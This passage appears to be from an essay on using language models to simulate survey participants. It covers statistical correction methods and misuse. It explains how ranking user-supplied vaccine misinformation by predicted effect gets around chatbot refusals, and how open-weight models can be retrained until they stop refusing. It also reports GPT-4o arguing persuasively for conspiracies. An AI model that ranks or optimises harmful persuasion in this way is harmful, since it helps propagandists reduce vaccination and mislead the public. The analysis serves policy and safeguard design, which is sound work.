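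Supporters of simulation accept part of the criticism. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of the method, lists five challenges for the field: diversity, bias, sycophancy, generalization and "alienness". Alienness is the worry that a model may reach humanlike answers in a way quite unlike a person's. The paper treats all five as problems researchers can make progress on.

Willer and his co-authors respond mainly by proposing that researchers use a model's predictions to choose what to test, then run an experiment on people to find out whether it works. This deals well with the danger of believing wrong predictions, because the experiment exposes them. It also partly answers the worry that predictions don't provide understanding. An ordinary experiment that compares two messages doesn't explain why one worked better either, but a result that contradicts a prediction at least shows researchers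 where an explanation is missing.

The answer does much less about the narrowing of research. If a lab has fifty candidate messages and tests the ten with the highest predictions, it will discover which of those ten the model overrated, but not which of the other forty it underrated. If many labs use the same model, they will tend to discard the same ideas. One remedy would be to reserve two of the ten places for messages drawn at random from the rest. This would slightly lower the lab's expected results, but over several experiments the lab would learn how much the screening misses.

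### Adding simulated data to a human experiment

Researchers can also use simulated answers in the analysis of an experiment, as long as they don't just pool them with the human ones. Suppose 200 people take part in the speed-limit experiment, 100 in each condition, and the measured effect is 0.5 points. A model simulates 10,000 people in each condition and predicts an effect of 0.8. The simulated people outnumber the real ones by a hundred to one, so pooling all the answers gives an effect of almost exactly 0.8 with a tiny margin of error, even if the model exaggerates the effect.

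A safer method uses the human data to estimate the model's error and subtract it. For each condition c, with Y for a person's actual answer and F(P, c) for the model's answer on behalf of someone with that profile,

corrected average = mean of F(P, c) over the 10,000 profiles + mean of [Y − F(P, c)] over the people in condition c.

| | Gardening text | Road-deaths text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
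| Model, for 10,000 profiles | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| People in the experiment | 4.2 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Model, for those same people | 5.0 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Correction (people minus model) | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Corrected average | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The model's average prediction was 5.9 for the people who read about road deaths and 5.8 for the 10,000 profiles. By chance, this group seems to have included slightly more people who already favoured lower limits, so the method subtracts 0.1 points from the measured effect. The model's exaggeration does not affect the result. If the profiles come from the same population as the participants, the two averages of F are equal in expectation and cancel, however bad the model is, which leaves the average human answer.

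A bad model can still make the estimate less precise. If the standard deviation is 1.6 points for people's answers and 0.8 for the model's, and the two correlate at 0.2 within each condition, using the predictions at full strength raises the variance of the estimate by about 5%. Multiplying them by 0.4 first lowers it by about 4%, the most possible at that correlation. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several estimators of this type improve precision, including some that choose a separate weight for each condition. They also provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

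A simpler option is to use the prediction as a covariate, an extra variable in the regression that estimates the effect. The researcher has the model predict how each participant would answer after reading the gardening text, regardless of which text that person read. Random assignment makes this prediction unrelated to the condition, so including it introduces essentially no bias in a reasonably large experiment. If the prediction depended on the text the person read, the covariate could absorb part of the treatment effect.

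With either method, the largest possible proportional reduction in variance is roughly the square of the correlation between predicted and actual answers within a condition. So the benefit depends on how well models predict individuals, which they did badly in the twin study. At a correlation of 0.197, a researcher would need about 960 participants instead of 1,000. GPT-4's skill at predicting which treatments work doesn't help here, because the correction removes the predicted effect. To benefit from that skill, she would have to use the prediction as a prior, and then its errors can bias her result. She may reduce the number of participants far more by asking them for their view of speed limits before they read anything. If that answer correlates at 0.7 with the later one, she needs only about half as many people.

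## Choosing harmful messages and the safeguards proposed

A lab that ranks fifty messages to find the one most likely to save lives follows the same steps as someone who ranks fifty false stories to find the most damaging one. AI companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for propaganda, though some chatbots refuse much more reliably than others. Ranking gets around these refusals because the user supplies the messages and asks the model only to predict how people would respond. The model writes nothing harmful, so a safeguard that checks for harmful writing would not block the request.

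### The test on vaccine posts

In the working paper, Hewitt and colleagues tested this with Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. The human data came from a study of vaccine content on Facebook that Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the larger of their two experiments involved 10,122 Americans and 90 widely shared articles about the vaccines. Participants said how willing they were to get vaccinated, saw one of the articles or a neutral post, and then answered again.

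GPT-4's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.49, or 0.96 after adjusting for sampling noise. This implies that only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects was real ((0.49/0.96)² ≈ 0.26) and the rest was noise. That much noise is expected, since only about 110 people can have seen each article. The adjustment was much smaller in the main archive, from 0.85 to 0.91.

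Because the correction is so large, the adjusted figure depends heavily on the estimate of the noise. If 35% of the variation were real instead of 26%, the adjusted correlation would be 0.83. If 24% were real, it would be 1, and any smaller share would put it above 1, which is impossible. So GPT-4 may have ranked the posts almost perfectly, but the data are also consistent with a clearly worse ranking.

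In the same test, the five posts that GPT-4 predicted would be most harmful had lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 percentage points. This figure needs no correction because the researchers picked the posts by prediction. If they had picked the five with the worst measured effects, some would have been there by chance, and the figure would be too high. The figure is still imprecise because it comes from roughly 560 people who saw those posts.

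In the other experiment by Allen and colleagues, with 8,603 participants, a single post that fact-checkers had debunked lowered intentions by 1.5 points on average. GPT-4's five choices were therefore nearly twice as harmful as a typical debunked post. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different posts, and the 90 articles probably included some that encouraged vaccination.

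A propagandist might have found equally harmful posts without GPT-4. Allen and colleagues had people rate how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted each headline was, and how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. Someone who chose the most alarming headlines about health would probably do quite well, and GPT-4's correlation with the measured effects doesn't show how much better it would do.

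These figures all date from 2024, but the Nature version also covers misuse. The abstract of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* lists it among the risks the authors assessed, and Bickley confirms that they again tested whether GPT-4 could identify posts likely to reduce COVID vaccination intentions.

### First- and second-order guardrails

A first-order guardrail stops a model from writing harmful content. Hewitt and colleagues proposed that companies add second-order guardrails, which would stop a model from simulating experiments on harmful treatments. A model with both would not write a false story about vaccines or predict how readers would respond to one written by someone else. The proposal exempts researchers who study harmful content and platforms that need to moderate it.

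The authors told OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about the risk three months before they released the working paper. Security researchers often do the same when they find a flaw in a program, so that its maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. A programmer can usually fix such a flaw without removing anything users want, but here the harmful use relies on the same ability as the useful ones, so a company can only try to control who uses that ability and for what.

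Bickley would extend the original proposal to protect against the use of AI to rank, optimize or target harmful persuasion. A guardrail that covers only simulated participants would miss a user who asks a model directly which of ten posts readers would find most convincing. The answers may be less accurate than those from a simulation, but a propagandist who wants to drop the weakest half of a list doesn't need much accuracy.

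### Why moderators need the same predictions

Content moderators could use the same predictions to decide what to review first. Scientific American describes a tool with a similar purpose, which predicts which health misinformation will cause real-world harm. Its developers, including the Cornell psychologist Valerie Reyna, trained an LLM to recognize the gist of a post, meaning its underlying message. They based this on Reyna's work on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people pay more attention to what information implies than to exactly what it states.

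A moderator also needs to know how many people will see a post. Allen and colleagues define the impact of a post as a combination of exposure and persuasive influence, which gives a simple rule for ordering the queue:

expected harm ≈ predicted drop in intentions per view × expected number of views.

Suppose a false story lowers intentions by 2.8 points and will get 10,000 views, while a misleading but accurate one lowers them by 0.8 points and will get a million. If each view is by a different person, the false story's total effect is equivalent to 280 people losing their intention, and the accurate story's to 8,000. A moderator who looked only at the predicted effect per view would review the false story first, even though the accurate one would do more harm.

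Facebook in early 2021 resembled this example. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million views, 0.3% of all views of links about the vaccines. According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, flagged content lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 points per Facebook user, while unflagged content that was sceptical of vaccines lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points. One unflagged story was about a rare case of a healthy young person dying after vaccination. Rand told MIT Sloan that such grey-area content does less harm per view than flagged content but gets far more views.

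Moderators can't delete accurate news stories just because they discourage vaccination. A platform could add context about how rare such deaths are, or recommend the story to fewer people, though both are contestable too. But a platform has some advantages over a propagandist in using the predictions. It knows how many views each post gets, and it can survey its users to find where the model is wrong.

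### Telling harmful simulations from legitimate ones

A health department that wants to raise vaccination rates might ask a model how thirty posts, including some that discourage vaccination, would affect people's vaccination intentions. A propagandist could use identical prompts to find the posts that the model predicts would leave those intentions lowest. A provider therefore can't tell from the text alone what the user will do with the answers.

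A provider can learn even less from a single request, which contains one post, one imagined person and one survey question for that person to answer. The user compares the posts later, on their own computer. The provider could learn more from the pattern across requests, because running 90 posts past 500 profiles takes 45,000 requests with much the same structure, which it could detect quite easily. It would then know that somebody was simulating an experiment on vaccine posts, but it would still have to find out who and why.

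To decide who is exempt, a provider could ask for proof of a university post and approval from an ethics board, or sign a contract with a platform. A journalist investigating a disinformation campaign, or a small charity deciding which rumours to answer first, may have neither the credentials nor a contract. Strict rules would deny them a useful tool, but loose rules would let a propagandist get access by posing as a charity.

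Providers also have to decide what counts as harmful. Most people would agree that a false story that keeps people from getting vaccinated is harmful, but most of the harm on Facebook came from stories that were largely accurate, which a filter for falsehoods would miss. Political messages are even harder to judge, because campaigns have tested attack advertisements on focus groups for decades, and a provider that refused to simulate responses to a true but unfair attack would be taking a position on ordinary campaigning.

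Any second-order guardrail should also produce an explicit refusal, so that researchers know which data they have lost. If the model instead gives bland answers whenever a post looks dangerous, the predicted effect of that post shrinks towards zero, and a researcher or moderator may conclude that a harmful post is safe.

### Open-weight models

A provider can monitor only its own servers, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run the 45,000 requests in private. The Nature version reports that prominent open-weight models also predict treatment effects well. A well-funded group could fine-tune such a model on public data from past experiments, as Kolluri and colleagues did.

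Second-order guardrails on commercial models would therefore do little against a government or a professional influence operation. They would do more against people with a chatbot subscription but no technical skills. They might also expose some careless professionals, since a provider that detects a suspicious series of simulations can investigate the account. These benefits are modest, so the guardrails are justified only if they put little burden on legitimate researchers.

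Developers of open-weight models could train them to refuse harmful simulations before releasing them. But these refusals would be weaker than a hosted model's, because anyone with the parameters can train the model further until it stops refusing.

### How much harm better selection would add

The Facebook figures allow a rough estimate of how many more vaccinations propagandists would have prevented by selecting posts as harmful as GPT-4's five choices. Flagged posts received 8.7 million views in early 2021. If each view had lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 points, as GPT-4's choices did, instead of 1.5, the extra 1.27 points would equal about 110,000 people's intentions. Allen and colleagues estimated that vaccine-sceptical content as a whole lowered intentions by 2.3 points among 233 million users, leading to about 3 million fewer vaccinations. That is a little over half a vaccination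 for each lost intention, so better selection would have prevented about 60,000 vaccinations. This is probably too high, since it assumes that nobody saw two flagged posts and that propagandists had been choosing no better than average.

60,000 is still a serious number, but it is only about 2% of the 3 million. If propagandists had instead used a model to find and promote the most discouraging accurate stories, and this had raised the average effect of vaccine-sceptical content by a tenth, it would have prevented about 300,000 vaccinations. Better selection does more damage when it applies to content that many people already see.

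A model that predicts which posts people will share or like could therefore be more dangerous than one that predicts which posts will persuade them. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* tested whether simulated people react to social media posts as real Serbian participants do. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect yes/no predictions, was 0.29. The researchers call this weak, but worry that someone could cheaply deploy thousands of such agents with no training data and little expertise.

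Writing persuasive messages is a separate ability from choosing them, and models are good at it. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues found that messages written by an LLM changed people's views on policy about as much as messages written by laypeople. Gallegos, Willer and colleagues (2026) tested labels as a possible safeguard in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. AI-written messages moved people's views on policies by almost 10 points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference. Such labels would do even less against a propagandist who uses a model to choose among posts that people wrote.

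Someone can also gain more by using a model both to write messages and to choose among them. If a model writes fifty versions of a message, their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and predictions correlate with effects at 0.61, as in the 2024 survey megastudies, then the version with the highest prediction can be expected to beat the average version by about 1.4 points. A first-order guardrail that stops the model from writing the fifty versions prevents this too, without having to detect the simulation.

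However, first-order guardrails don't always hold, most clearly in conversation. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. A version without the usual guardrails raised belief when arguing for the theory as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had very similar effects. People also rated the model more positively, and came to trust AI more, when it argued for the conspiracy.

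Costello and colleagues report two possible remedies from the same experiments. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and a later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. The accuracy instruction restricts only what a model asserts. It would not stop a model from ranking posts, because a prediction that a false story will frighten people can be accurate.

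Conversation can move people much further than a single post. In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) found that one openly persuasive conversation about an economic policy moved opinion by 21 percentage points. A chatbot that covertly argued against users' views whenever the policy came up moved opinion by only 1 point over eight weeks. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 2.77 points for the vaccine posts, because opinions about an economic policy may be easier to change than intentions to get vaccinated. The 21-point effect also required people to talk with a chatbot that was arguing with them, whereas a Facebook post can reach millions of people who did not seek it out.
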